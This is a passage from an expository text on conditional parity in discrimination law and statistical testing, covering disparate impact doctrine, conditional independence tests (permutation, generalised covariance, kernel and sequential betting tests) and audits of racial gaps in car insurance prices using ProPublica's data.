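United States law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, from *disparate impact*, which concerns unjustified effects. To test for disparate treatment, researchers usually run a "kitchen-sink regression", which controls for every factor that might have influenced the decision. Including many attributes in z makes sense here because they want to know whether race made a difference beyond those factors. But Grossman and colleagues warn that researchers implicitly accept every factor they control for as free of racial motives. If an employer deliberately chose a neutral-looking requirement to exclude Black applicants, controlling for it would hide the intent.

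A disparate impact case usually has three stages, and each needs a different comparison. The claimant first shows that a policy affects the groups unequally, typically by comparing their selection rates without conditioning on any z. The four-fifths ratio is a common measure at this stage, although Raghavan and Kim (2024) stress that it is not a legal rule. Courts sometimes restrict even this comparison. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court refused to compare the racial mix of skilled workers at salmon canneries with that of unskilled workers there. It required a comparison with people in the labour market who were qualified for the skilled jobs.

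The employer then has to justify the difference, which introduces qualifications as z. Grossman and his co-authors contrast the diploma in *Griggs* with a computer science degree for a software engineer. The degree requirement also excludes a larger share of Black candidates, but it is lawful if the degree teaches skills needed for the job.

If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another feasible policy would serve the same purpose with a smaller disparity. This last stage compares two policies rather than two groups of people, so a policy can be open to challenge whatever z its defenders choose. Grossman and colleagues made such a comparison for about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022 and found that searching everyone above a certain level of estimated risk could uncover more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps.

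In the United Kingdom, *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. It requires no hostile motive, and there is no general defence of justification. Courts also treat an exact proxy as if it were the characteristic. Sargeant and Magnusson give the examples of pregnancy as a proxy for sex, and a state retirement age that differed between men and women. An exact proxy cannot serve as z, because its strata would contain only one sex or would separate people by the difference in dispute.

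In both the United Kingdom and the European Union, *indirect discrimination* broadly means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the decision maker can justify the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Suppose a shop hires only people who can reach its high shelves, which excludes more women than men. Height belongs in z only if the shop needs tall staff. If a stepladder would be enough, comparing people of equal height would conceal the disadvantage, as controlling for diplomas would have done in *Griggs*.

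### Was department a fair control at Berkeley?

Whether to control for department at Berkeley depends on whose conduct is in question. An admissions committee chooses only among the people who apply to its own department, so a woman who claims that a committee treated her worse than a man should compare herself with the men who applied to the same department. Bickel and his co-authors found the committees fair on the whole and attributed the overall gap to earlier influences that steered women towards crowded fields.

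But the university also decides how many places each department has. Suppose it gave few places to the subjects that women preferred and had no good academic or financial reason for doing so. A woman could then challenge the distribution of places, and controlling for department would remove the effect she was complaining about. Part of the gap might be justified if some departments needed expensive laboratories or had too few qualified teachers, but the university would have to show this with evidence that is not in the admissions figures.

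A third complaint might be that society steered women away from certain subjects before they applied. Here department is a consequence of sex, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object to controlling for it. But the complaint would be against schools and society more than against an admissions committee. It can therefore be fair to control for an attribute when assessing one complaint and unfair when assessing another.

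### Can firms choose z to suit themselves?

If firms may choose their own discriminatory attributes, they can excuse almost any disparity. In the New York data, the odds of a frisk for Black pedestrians were 1.2 times those for White pedestrians when researchers controlled for everything, and 2.0 times when they controlled only for risk, using the same stops. A police department that saw both figures first would have a reason to publish the smaller one. With ten possible controls, an analyst can choose from 1,024 different lists.

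A supporter of conditional parity can reply that it makes the choice of z visible. Critics can dispute a claim of parity given zip code more easily than a claim to be "fair", because it states exactly which difference the firm wants to excuse. A firm that must name z before seeing the results also can't search for the list of attributes that makes it look best. A firm that leaves z out and reports only overall rates is still making a choice, because it treats every other difference between people as irrelevant.

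The reply is convincing against a firm that searches for a good result, but less convincing against one that openly chooses a bad z. Duke Power openly required a diploma, and Black employees won because a court could examine the requirement and reject it. Disclosure therefore needs a rule about who must justify the choice. Under disparate impact law, the defendant must justify it once the claimant has shown an adverse impact.

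Banks and colleagues (2026) report in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that President Trump condemned disparate impact in an executive order and directed US federal agencies to "eliminate the use of" this form of liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains part of Title VII, and private claimants can still rely on it in court. Some states, including Illinois and California, also have broader disparate impact laws. But claimants can expect less help from federal investigators, who can often obtain data that an individual cannot.

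Scholars disagree about how well disparate impact doctrine suits software, even where it still applies. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, describe a consensus that existing civil rights law can't keep up with algorithmic decisions, and argue the reverse. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) defends the doctrine on the ground that companies often keep their data and models secret and some models are too complex to interpret. Secrecy and complexity can make it nearly impossible to discover whether software treats people differently because of their identity, but a claimant can show an adverse impact from the outcomes alone.

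## How is conditional parity tested on data?

Conditional parity concerns probabilities, but an auditor sees only a sample of decisions, and even an impartial decision maker will produce some gaps by chance. A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, here x ⊥ a | z, and rejects it if the data would be very unusual if it were true. The *false positive rate*, or Type I error rate, is how often the test rejects when conditional parity holds. The auditor sets a limit on this rate in advance, called the nominal level, which is usually 5%. The test's *power* is how often it rejects when conditional parity fails.

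### Shuffling within strata

Testing is easiest when z has only a few values. In the earlier example, two departments each have 50 male and 50 female applicants. The first admits 30 men and 20 women, and the second admits 10 men and 20 women. If sex makes no difference in the first department, any 50 of its applicants were as likely as any other 50 to get the places. We can therefore use a *permutation test*, in which we shuffle the 50 places among the 100 applicants many times and count how many go to women each time.

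| Department | Women admitted | Average in shuffles | Standard deviation in shuffles | Squared distance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Second | 20 | 15 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

We then combine the departments by adding their squared distances, because the differences from the average, −5 and +5, would cancel out and the test would find nothing. The total is 8.7. Shuffles of both departments reach that total only a little over 1% of the time. This share, the *p-value*, is below 5%, so we reject parity given the department.

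Testing each stratum separately and treating any rejection as a violation of conditional parity produces too many false alarms. With 20 strata and a 5% test in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if conditional parity holds everywhere.

Shah and Peters (2018) note in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that combining tests across strata reduces the problem to testing ordinary independence within each stratum. Sutherland (2026) proves in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that this approach can work for any z with separate, countable values. A suitable test keeps its false positive rate within the set limit at every sample size and detects any violation given enough data.

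However, "enough data" can mean a great deal of data. Suppose each stratum contains one man and one woman, and exactly one of them gets a place. The squared distance is the same whoever gets it, so the sum of squares can't be used to detect whether one sex is favored. Adding the signed differences still detects a disparity if men win most of the pairs, but gaps in opposite directions again cancel out.

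### When almost every value of z is different

Income, risk scores and experience measured in days are continuous, or nearly so. If z is one of these, almost everyone has a different value of it, so an auditor can find few people with the same value to compare.

Grouping similar values of z into bins creates strata but can cause false alarms. Suppose a firm pays women and men alike $2,000 more for each year of experience. An auditor puts everyone with five to ten years' experience into one bin, where the men average eight years and the women seven. The men in the bin earn $2,000 more on average, although the firm satisfies conditional parity. More data would make the auditor more confident in this false result. Narrower bins reduce the error but contain fewer people, especially when z combines several attributes.

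A regression avoids bins by assuming a form for the relationship, such as a straight line. But according to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), regression tests generally check whether the groups' averages are the same at each z, which is weaker than conditional independence. They test conditional independence itself only if the assumed model is correct.

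### Multiplying what is left over

Shah and Peters propose a more flexible test, the *generalised covariance measure*. It uses any suitable machine learning method to predict the outcome from z and, separately, the protected attribute from z. For each person i, we multiply the two remainders:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − predicted xᵢ) × (aᵢ − predicted aᵢ).

Suppose that 40% of the employees with eight years' experience are women, and that a is 1 for women and 0 for men. The prediction for a is then 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for a woman and −0.4 for a man. A woman who earns $5,000 less than her experience predicts has a product of −3,000, and a man who earns $5,000 more than predicted has a product of −2,000. If the products are negative on average, women tend to earn less than men with the same experience. The test statistic is

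T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where n is the number of people. If conditional parity holds and the predictions are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. Values beyond ±1.96 then occur about 5% of the time.

The two predictions are good enough if the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This holds if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which many methods achieve when the true relationships are fairly smooth. Suppose that R has a standard deviation of 1 and that the product of the two prediction errors averages 0.01. This shifts T by 0.1 with 100 people, by 1 with 10,000 and by 10 with a million. Errors that barely affect the test with 100 people therefore make a false alarm almost certain with a million.

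The generalised covariance measure also misses some violations completely. It compares averages, so it would miss the difference in the earlier example, where analysts had equal average pay but different pay distributions. It also averages over z, so opposite gaps at different levels of experience can cancel out. A weighted version reduces this second problem by weighting values of z differently.

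Shah and Peters show that testing the remainders for any kind of dependence can cause false alarms. Let a be age. Suppose that senior staff vary widely in both age and pay, that junior staff vary little in either, and that within each post age gives no information about pay. Someone whose age is far from the average for their post is probably senior, so their pay is also more likely to be far from the average for their post. The remainders are therefore dependent even though conditional parity holds, so a test has to take z into account even after using it for prediction.

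### The kernel test

Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, developed a test that does this, and Ritov and colleagues adopted it for conditional parity. A *kernel* is a formula for how similar two values are. The common Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. If σ is $5,000, two equal salaries have a similarity of 1, salaries $5,000 apart have 0.61, and salaries $20,000 apart have almost 0. Each kernel corresponds to a large family of *features*, which are functions of the salary, such as a curve that peaks near $50,000. By using all these features at once, the test can pick up differences in spread or shape as well as in averages. It has five steps:

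1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of people in outcome, in protected attribute and in z.
2. Predict the features of x and of a from z. The method, *kernel ridge regression*, relies mostly on people with similar values of z and penalises predictions that change too abruptly.
3. Subtract the predictions and recalculate the similarities from the remainders.
4. For every pair of people, multiply the similarity of their outcome remainders by the similarity of their protected-attribute remainders. Add up the products and divide by n. The result is large if people with similar outcome remainders also tend to have similar protected-attribute remainders.
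5. Compare the result with its distribution under conditional independence, which is approximately that of a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables. A computer can simulate this distribution, or a gamma distribution can approximate it more quickly.

Ritov and colleagues express the quantity behind this test as an operator, which we can think of as an infinite table of covariances between features:

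Σ₍ₓ,z₎,ₐ|z = Σ₍ₓ,z₎,ₐ − Σ₍ₓ,z₎,z Σz,z⁻¹ Σz,ₐ.

The first term on the right contains the covariance of every feature of x and z together with every feature of a. The second term is the part of that covariance that z accounts for. In it, Σz,ₐ describes how z is related to the protected attribute, and Σ₍ₓ,z₎,z describes how it is related to the outcome. The inverse Σz,z⁻¹ adjusts for how much z itself varies, as dividing by a variance does in ordinary regression. For single numbers and straight-line relationships, the formula becomes

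cov(x, a) − cov(x, z) × cov(z, a) / var(z).

If z has a variance of 4, a covariance of 8 with x and a covariance of 2 with a, it accounts for 8 × 2 / 4 = 4 of the covariance between x and a. If the total covariance between x and a is 5, z leaves 1 unexplained.

The operator includes z alongside x because the formula would otherwise give only the average covariance over all values of z, and opposite gaps in two departments could cancel. Including z adds features that are large in one region of z and small elsewhere, so both gaps would show up. Ritov and colleagues cite a theorem by Fukumizu and co-authors that, with sufficiently rich kernels, the operator is zero exactly when x ⊥ a | z. The test statistic is the sum of the squared entries of the estimated operator. The estimate adds a small multiple of the identity to Σz,z before inverting it, because the inverse would otherwise be unstable.

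That small multiple and the scale of the kernel on z control how closely the predictions follow the data. Zhang and colleagues warn that overly smooth predictions leave some of the effect of z in the remainders, which causes false positives. Predictions that follow the data too closely remove real dependence, so the test misses violations. In simulations with 200 or 400 observations and up to five conditioning variables, the false positive rate was close to the nominal 1% or 5%. The test missed more violations with each added conditioning variable, but far fewer with 400 observations than with 200.

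Step 5 relies on a proof sketch by Zhang and colleagues that the statistic has the stated distribution in large samples. Sutherland reports that the sketch wrongly applies a property of perfect predictions to estimated ones, and that one of the original authors has acknowledged the gap.

### Why no test works for every distribution

When z is continuous, any useful test of conditional independence needs some assumptions about the distribution of the data. Shah and Peters proved that if a test's false positive rate is at most 5% for *every* distribution that satisfies conditional independence, then its power is at most 5% against *every* distribution that violates it. An auditor could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random one time in 20. This holds even if the outcome is a yes-or-no decision and the protected attribute has only two values, because the difficulty comes from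 z.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where conditional independence holds but practically any test will reject it. Let D be the thirtieth decimal digit of z, and let x and a each equal D plus separate random noise. Once we know z exactly, we know D, so we learn nothing more about x from a. But to anyone who doesn't look at that digit, x and a will seem strongly related at every level of z.

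The proof uses the same construction for any violation that a test can detect. It encodes the outcome in binary and places those digits far down in the digits of z. This barely changes z, so samples look almost the same and the test still rejects. But z now reveals the outcome almost exactly, so the protected attribute adds no further information about it and conditional independence holds. The test therefore has too many false positives for this new distribution.

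Lenders don't set credit limits by tiny fractions of a dollar of income, and real records are rounded anyway. Rounding income to the nearest dollar makes z discrete, so strictly speaking the theorem no longer applies. But if almost every applicant still has a different income, the strata are too small and a stratified test has little power. To get more power, the auditor has to assume something about how decisions or groups vary with income, for example that applicants with incomes of $50,000 and $50,001 have similar chances of getting a given credit limit.

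Shah and Peters also show the problem with less contrived data. They let x and a follow the same wavy curve in z, each with its own noise, so x and a were conditionally independent given z. At each sample size (100, 1,000 and 10,000), they could make the curve so wavy that the prediction method could not learn it, and the generalised covariance measure then rejected conditional independence more than 5% of the time.

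Most practical tests meet a weaker standard than the theorem requires. They guarantee only that, for each distribution satisfying conditional independence, the false positive rate eventually settles at or below 5% as the sample grows. Sutherland proves that any such test detects some violations with a probability barely above 5%, even with unlimited data and smooth distributions. Sutherland also constructs a test of this kind that has some power against every violation and, in large samples, almost certainly detects all violations above a chosen size, but no sample size is large enough to guarantee its false positive rate for all distributions.

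*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a test can eventually give the right answer if either the distribution of the outcome or the distribution of the protected attribute varies regularly with z. So a lender's sudden cut-off at a credit score of 700 would not rule out a test if the mix of groups changed gradually with the score.

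### False alarms from poor predictions

Tests often fail on ordinary data, and He and colleagues trace these failures to errors in the two predictions rather than to hidden digits. If both predictions are too low at the same values of z, both remainders will be too high there, so the test will falsely indicate dependence. The same researchers also prove that someone who knew the correct predictions could build a kernel test that never exceeds its nominal false positive rate and detects any violation given enough data.

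In one simulation, z consisted of three numbers. The simulation used 200 observations to fit the predictions and another 200 for the test, which had a nominal level of 5%.

| Which part of z affects x and a | False positives | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| The same number affects both | 21% | 0% |
| Different numbers affect each | 10% | 8% |

The errors are more likely to coincide when x and a depend on the same part of z. This is common in discrimination cases, since an attribute such as work experience may be strongly related to both pay and age. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the 10% figure has a margin of error of about 6 points and by itself is only weak evidence of a problem. The 21% figure is clearly too high.

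Better predictions reduced the false positives. In a related simulation with a single z, the false positive rate rose well above 5% for some settings when the researchers fitted the predictions to 200 observations, but not when they used 1,000. They found the same pattern when they tested whether one region of a photographed face helps to predict the person's age once the rest of the image is known. Replacing a network that had already learned from other images with one trained from scratch made the age predictions worse and lowered the p-values for every region, so an auditor using the worse model would have found stronger evidence of dependence in the same photographs.

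He and colleagues also show that the generalised covariance measure is almost a special case of the kernel test, one that uses only x and a themselves as features and gives every value of z the same weight. This makes the kernel on z especially important, because it determines which people the test compares. In another simulation, the link between x and a was positive at some values of z and negative at others, and averaged to zero. The generalised covariance measure could not detect this link. A kernel test could, but only with a suitable scale for z. If the scale was too wide, the opposite links cancelled out, and if it was too narrow, the test had too few similar people to compare.

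Earlier researchers often reused the scale that gave the best predictions. He and colleagues instead use a separate part of the data to choose the scale that makes dependence stand out most clearly from noise. This raises the test's power but can raise its false positive rate, because the clearest apparent dependence may come from prediction errors. Splitting the data does not solve this problem, since the same faulty predictions affect both parts.

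### When the distribution of the protected attribute is known

An auditor who knows the distribution of the protected attribute a conditional on z can avoid these errors. In a *conditional randomisation test*, the auditor draws a new protected attribute for each person from that distribution, recalculates the test statistic and repeats this many times. The auditor rejects conditional parity if the real statistic is more extreme than nearly all the simulated ones. This keeps the false positive rate within its limit at any sample size, even if z is continuous, and the test can have high power.

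Researchers know this distribution when they create it themselves. If an audit gives each résumé a Black or a White name by tossing a coin, the probability of either name is one half whatever else the résumé contains. With company records, an auditor would have to estimate the distribution, such as the proportion of women at each level of experience, and errors in that estimate can again cause false alarms.

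### Testing while data arrive

A regulator may want to check a lender every month and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If it repeats a 5% test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing, just as it does when the test is repeated in every stratum.

He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, turn the kernel test into a series of bets against conditional independence. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each new batch of data, the auditor stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth W. The batch then determines a payoff V, and the wealth becomes

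W × (1 + λV).

The payoff measures whether the new batch shows the same dependence as the earlier data. It is close to 1 if there is a clear violation and averages no more than 0 if conditional independence holds. The auditor rejects conditional independence once the wealth reaches 20 (1/0.05). If conditional independence holds, the probability of *ever* reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can look at the results at any time. If the auditor stakes half the wealth each time and every payoff is 1, the wealth passes 20 after eight batches.

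The 5% guarantee holds exactly only if the payoffs average no more than 0 under conditional independence. In practice, He and Sutherland have to estimate the predictions and approximate the correction that keeps the bets fair. They prove a looser bound for this case, equal to 5% multiplied by a factor that grows with the prediction errors and the number of bets.

They compared their test with three sequential tests that assume the distribution of one variable given z is known. All four kept false positives under control in simulations where that distribution was known. The results differed when the tests had to estimate it from the incoming data. One comparison used car insurance prices from four US states, which they had shuffled among areas with similar risk so that any rejection would be a false positive. Two of the other tests rejected almost every time. The third had fewer false positives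 but little power on the original prices, while the new test had few false positives and competitive or better power.

These results combine insurers by majority vote within each state. A state counts as a false positive only if the test wrongly rejects for most of its insurers, so the false positive rate for a single insurer could be considerably higher than the rate for the state.

### Interpreting the result

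If a test's assumptions hold, a rejection is evidence that the outcome depends on the protected attribute for at least some values of z. It does not show how large the difference is. With 500,000 men and 500,000 women in one stratum, a test would almost certainly detect a difference of half a percentage point between hiring rates near 50%. Whether that difference matters depends on the tolerance ε.

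When z is continuous, the test may also reject because the predictions are poor. An auditor can check for this by shuffling outcomes among people with similar values of z, as He and Sutherland did, and counting how often the test rejects. If it rejects on 20% of the shuffled datasets at a nominal 5% level, a rejection on the real data is much weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The auditor can also check whether the test still rejects with a more accurate prediction method.

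A violation may still exist when a test fails to reject conditional parity. With 200 men and 200 women in one stratum and true hiring rates of 55% and 45%, a test at the 5% significance level would miss the difference about half the time. Some tests also can't detect certain kinds of difference. The generalised covariance measure, for example, misses gaps in opposite directions that cancel out. Because the null hypothesis is that conditional parity holds, scarce data and weak tests both favour the decision maker. A firm that wants to demonstrate near-parity should use an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the gap exceeds the tolerance.

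## Do car insurers charge minority areas more at equal risk?

In 2015 the Consumer Federation of America reported that drivers in predominantly African-American neighbourhoods paid 70% more for car insurance, on average, than drivers elsewhere. A trade association replied that insurance rates are "color-blind and solely based on risk". The two sides were using different discriminatory attributes. The federation compared all neighbourhoods, while the association implied that the comparison should include only neighbourhoods of equal risk. Two years later ProPublica, working with Consumer Reports, published data that allow a comparison at equal risk.

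### One driver in thousands of zip codes

ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* uses 30 million quotes that a commercial provider supplied for 44 kinds of driver. The main analysis covers only one of these, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry about 13,000 miles a year. Because only her address changes, her age, record and credit can't explain why the same insurer quotes her different prices at different addresses. ProPublica looked at the price of liability cover, which pays for injuries and damage that she causes to others.

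It measured the risk of each zip code by

average loss = dollars paid out for liability claims / number of insured cars.

Both figures cover all insurers together. If they paid out $1.79 million on 10,000 insured cars, the average loss would be $179. ProPublica asked every state for this information, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas provided it.

In conditional parity terms, x is the quoted premium, a is the minority share of the zip code's residents, and z is the average loss. The protected attribute, a, describes the area, not the driver. A Black teacher and a White teacher at the same address would get the same quote, so the data can show only whether insurers charge more where more minority residents live.

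ProPublica mainly compared zip codes with high average losses, where it could find minority and other areas of similar risk. In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged over 10% more, on average, in minority areas. So did 9 of 18 companies in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, which regulates insurers much more strictly than Illinois. In Missouri, 21 of 25 companies had price differences that risk did not seem to justify. A 1998 study of Missouri also used losses by zip code and found no evidence of racial discrimination, but it did not examine companies individually.

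### Which insurers fail the test

Ritov and colleagues applied the kernel test to 98,441 of the quotes. Their null hypothesis was that an insurer's premium is independent of the minority share, given the average loss.

Seven of the nine insurers tested in California failed, each with a p-value below 0.001. They were Allstate, Farmers, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide, Progressive, State Farm and USAA. The other two, Berkshire Hathaway (which includes Geico) and Mercury, had p-values of 0.488 and 0.925. All 15 insurance groups tested in Illinois and all 8 in Texas also failed. The Illinois test left out Chicago, where state law requires each insurer to charge a single price for bodily injury cover throughout the city.

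Failing the test shows that premiums depend on the minority share, but not that minority areas pay more. Allstate failed in California, yet ProPublica found that its premiums in risky minority areas there were about 2% lower than in similar areas. Both can be true because ProPublica's figure covers only zip codes with average losses above $250, while the test covers the whole state. The p-values are also a poor guide to the size of the gap. State Farm and Liberty Mutual both had p-values below 0.001 in California, but ProPublica's gap was 6% for State Farm and 33% for Liberty Mutual Fire, Liberty Mutual's largest outlier.

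Some of the failures could be false alarms, which the kernel test produces when it predicts the premium or the minority share poorly from z. The results for Mercury and Berkshire Hathaway at least show that the test does not always reject on data of this kind.

### What a cut-off hides

Ritov and colleagues then tested California again with a yes-or-no attribute in place of the minority share. The state's insurance department calls a zip code "underserved" if at least two thirds of its residents belong to minorities, its income is below the median and an unusually high share of its drivers are uninsured. Of the 1,648 zip codes in the data, 145 meet this definition. Six of the seven insurers failed again, but Progressive now had a p-value of 0.365.

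To find out why, Ritov and colleagues divided the zip codes by minority share alone and moved the cut-off in steps.

| Minority area means a share of at least | p-value for Progressive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.297 |
| 20% | 0.778 |
| 30% | 0.698 |
| 40% | 0.002 |
| 50% | below 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.010 |
| 70% | 0.110 |
| 80% | 0.061 |
| 90% | 0.009 |

At a 5% significance level, Progressive fails at four of the nine cut-offs. It fails clearly when the share is left as a continuous number.

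If premiums are independent of the minority share at equal risk, they are also independent of any grouping based on that share, but independence from one grouping does not guarantee independence from the share itself. Suppose an insurer charges $400 in zip codes with a 10% minority share, $500 at 40%, $400 at 60% and $500 at 90%, all at the same risk and with equal numbers of zip codes at each share. With a cut-off of 50%, premiums are $400 in half the zip codes on each side and $500 in the other half, so parity holds between the two groups. Yet within each group, premiums are $100 higher in the zip codes with the larger minority share.

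A cut-off can also leave few zip codes in one of the groups, which makes the test less likely to detect a difference, so Progressive's higher p-values are not evidence of equal treatment. Anyone who chooses the cut-off after seeing such a table can choose one that gives the result they want. An auditor can avoid this by treating the minority share as a continuous variable, which requires no cut-off.

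### A price formula has no random error

The kernel test does not measure how much more anyone pays. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, estimated this for 34 Illinois insurers, using ProPublica's quotes for the same teacher in 923 zip codes. They counted a zip code as a minority area if at least half its residents were not White, which was true of 104. For each insurer they fitted the regression

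log(premium) = constant + β × minority + γ × log(average loss) + ψ × Chicago + remainder.

"Minority" is 1 for minority zip codes and 0 for the rest, and "Chicago" is 1 for zip codes in Chicago and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β is the gap between minority and other areas, holding average loss and location in Chicago constant. For instance, a β of 0.087 means that premiums are 9% higher in minority areas.

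An auditor also needs the *standard error* of β, which indicates how far the estimate might be from the true value. Statistical software usually calculates it on the assumption that the remainder is random noise with the same spread everywhere. But an insurer's formula normally contains no noise and gives the same price for the same details. The remainder is the part of the price that the regression is too simple to reproduce, such as surcharges for certain territories, and it may vary more in minority areas than elsewhere.

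The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of zip codes, since a different sample would give a different β. Huang and Hooker treat the zip codes as random draws. This assumption suits an audit that samples customers from a large portfolio better than it suits these data, which cover much of a single state.

A simple comparison of two averages shows what goes wrong. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of zip codes in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ the spread of the remainders in each, and s their spread overall. The usual formula and the correct one for the squared standard error are

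s² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) and s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂.

Suppose there are 100 minority zip codes with a spread of $100 and 800 others with a spread of $50. The usual formula gives a standard error of $6.10, but the correct figure is $10.20. If the two spreads are swapped, the usual formula gives $10.20 and the correct figure is $6.10. So the usual formula may make an estimate look more or less certain than it is.

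For a full regression, Huang and Hooker use a *sandwich estimator*, which takes each zip code's own remainder into account. Its standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. Using it did not change the verdict on any of the 34 insurers, because the gaps were large enough for either method to detect, but it could change the verdict on an insurer with a smaller gap.

### Making the insurer prove parity

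Huang and Hooker also reversed the burden of proof by using an equivalence test. Its null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance δ:

H₀: |gap| ≥ δ.

The insurer passes only if the data rule this out. At the 5% level, this requires the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie entirely between −δ and δ. Drug regulators have used such tests since the 1980s to establish that two products are equivalent.

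Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. Suppose the tolerance is $18.51 a year. An insurer whose interval for the gap runs from $2 to $12 passes, although an ordinary test would report a significant gap. One whose interval runs from $25 to $45 fails. If the interval runs from −$5 to $40, the verdict is "insufficient information", whereas an ordinary test would report no significant gap. A larger sample narrows the interval, which helps an insurer with a small true gap pass. In an ordinary test, a larger sample would make that gap more likely to be significant.

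Huang and Hooker chose two tolerances. One is $18.51, which is 5% of the average premium of $370. The other requires the ratio of premiums in the two kinds of area to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. An insurer had to meet both to pass, and all 34 failed. The estimated gaps ran from $34 a year at Garrison to $158 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty.

These dollar amounts come from applying each insurer's percentage gap to the $370 average for all insurers, so they are not exactly what that insurer's customers pay. The 34 results are also not independent. For example, State Farm's two companies have identical gaps.

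The claim that every insurer failed may understate how much the choice of tolerance matters. The table below applies the three verdicts to Huang and Hooker's published intervals at each tolerance.

| Tolerance | Pass | Fail | Insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the average premium | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 | 17 | 9 | 8 |

If only the ratio counted, a premium up to 25% higher would be acceptable, so half the insurers would have proved parity. At the average premium, 25% is about $92 a year.

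### Is the risk measure a proxy?

Huang and Hooker also tested for *proxy discrimination*, where a pricing variable stands in for the protected attribute. They fitted the regression with and without the minority variable and compared the coefficients on average loss. If the coefficient shrinks when the minority variable is added, average loss was partly standing in for it. They flagged an insurer if the change was statistically significant and larger than 10%, a threshold they describe as their own judgement.

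The usual calculation treats the two regressions as independent and adds their variances. But both use the same prices, so their errors move together, and the variance of the difference is

Var(first) + Var(second) − 2 × Cov(first, second).

If two coefficients each have a standard error of 10 and their correlation is 0.99, the standard error of their difference is 1.4, but the usual method ignores the correlation and gives 14.1. Correcting this in the Illinois data reduced the standard error by 92% on average. All 34 insurers then had a significant change, compared with none before the correction, and 16 of them also exceeded the 10% threshold.

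This adds less to the parity test than it appears to. By the algebra of regression, the change in the coefficient equals β times a number that describes how minority status is related to average loss. That number depends only on the zip codes, so it is about 0.09 here for every insurer, and any insurer with a gap at equal risk will also show a change in the coefficient. Whether an insurer exceeds the 10% threshold depends partly on how closely its prices follow average loss. USAA Casualty exceeds it with a gap of only $35 because its prices respond weakly to average loss, while State Farm does not exceed it with a gap of $92.

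The test also used average loss because the public data contain no other pricing variable. An audit of real proxies would need the variables insurers use in their formulas, such as occupation or credit history.

### Does average loss measure risk?

The insurance industry rejected ProPublica's analysis. In *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (Insurance Journal, 2017), the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, said that the reporters were "not making an apples-to-apples comparison" because they compared one insurer's premiums for one careful teacher with the losses of all drivers at all insurers. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the insurance regulators of California and Illinois also criticised the method.

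ProPublica and Consumer Reports replied that insurers do not release their own losses by zip code, and offered to analyse them if they did, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017). ProPublica had also repeated its analysis for all 44 kinds of driver, with similar results. It had found internal loss figures, too, in a document that Nationwide filed in California. Their correlation with the state's figures was only 0.43, which supports the industry's complaint that the state's figures are a poor guide to a single insurer's losses. But when ProPublica used the internal losses for Nationwide's subsidiary Allied, the gap rose from 14% to 21%.

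If groups differ in their true average risk, even purely random errors in measured risk create a false price gap between them, always in the same direction. This weakens ProPublica's further argument that differences between an insurer's risk and the state's figures were unlikely to produce higher prices in minority areas so consistently.

In Huang and Hooker's data, the average loss is $161 in White areas and $179 in minority areas. As an illustration rather than an estimate, imagine an insurer that ignores the minority share and charges $2.27 for every dollar of true risk, the ratio of the average premium to the average loss in Illinois. Suppose also that the state's figure for each zip code is its true risk plus a random error, and that these errors account for half the variation in the figures within each group.

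Suppose two zip codes, one from each group, both have a recorded loss of $170. The one in the White group is $9 above its group's average. Half of such a difference is typically error, so that zip code's true risk is $165.50 on average. The one in the minority group is $9 below its group's average, so its true risk is $174.50 on average. The insurer charges $20 more in the minority area because the true risk there is $9 higher, but an auditor who relies on the recorded losses will see equal risk and unequal prices.

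In general,

false gap = price per dollar of risk × difference in average true risk × share of variation due to error.

| Share of variation due to error | False gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | $4 |
| 25% | $10 |
| 50% | $20 |
| 100% | $41 |

An insurer that charges purely by risk would therefore exceed the $18.51 tolerance if errors made up a little under half the variation. But the false gap can't exceed $41 under these assumptions, and only three of the 34 insurers had gaps smaller than that. Random error could explain the larger gaps only if prices rose more steeply with risk than in this example, or if the two groups differed more in true risk. The calculation also omits the control for Chicago, which changes the relevant difference in average risk.

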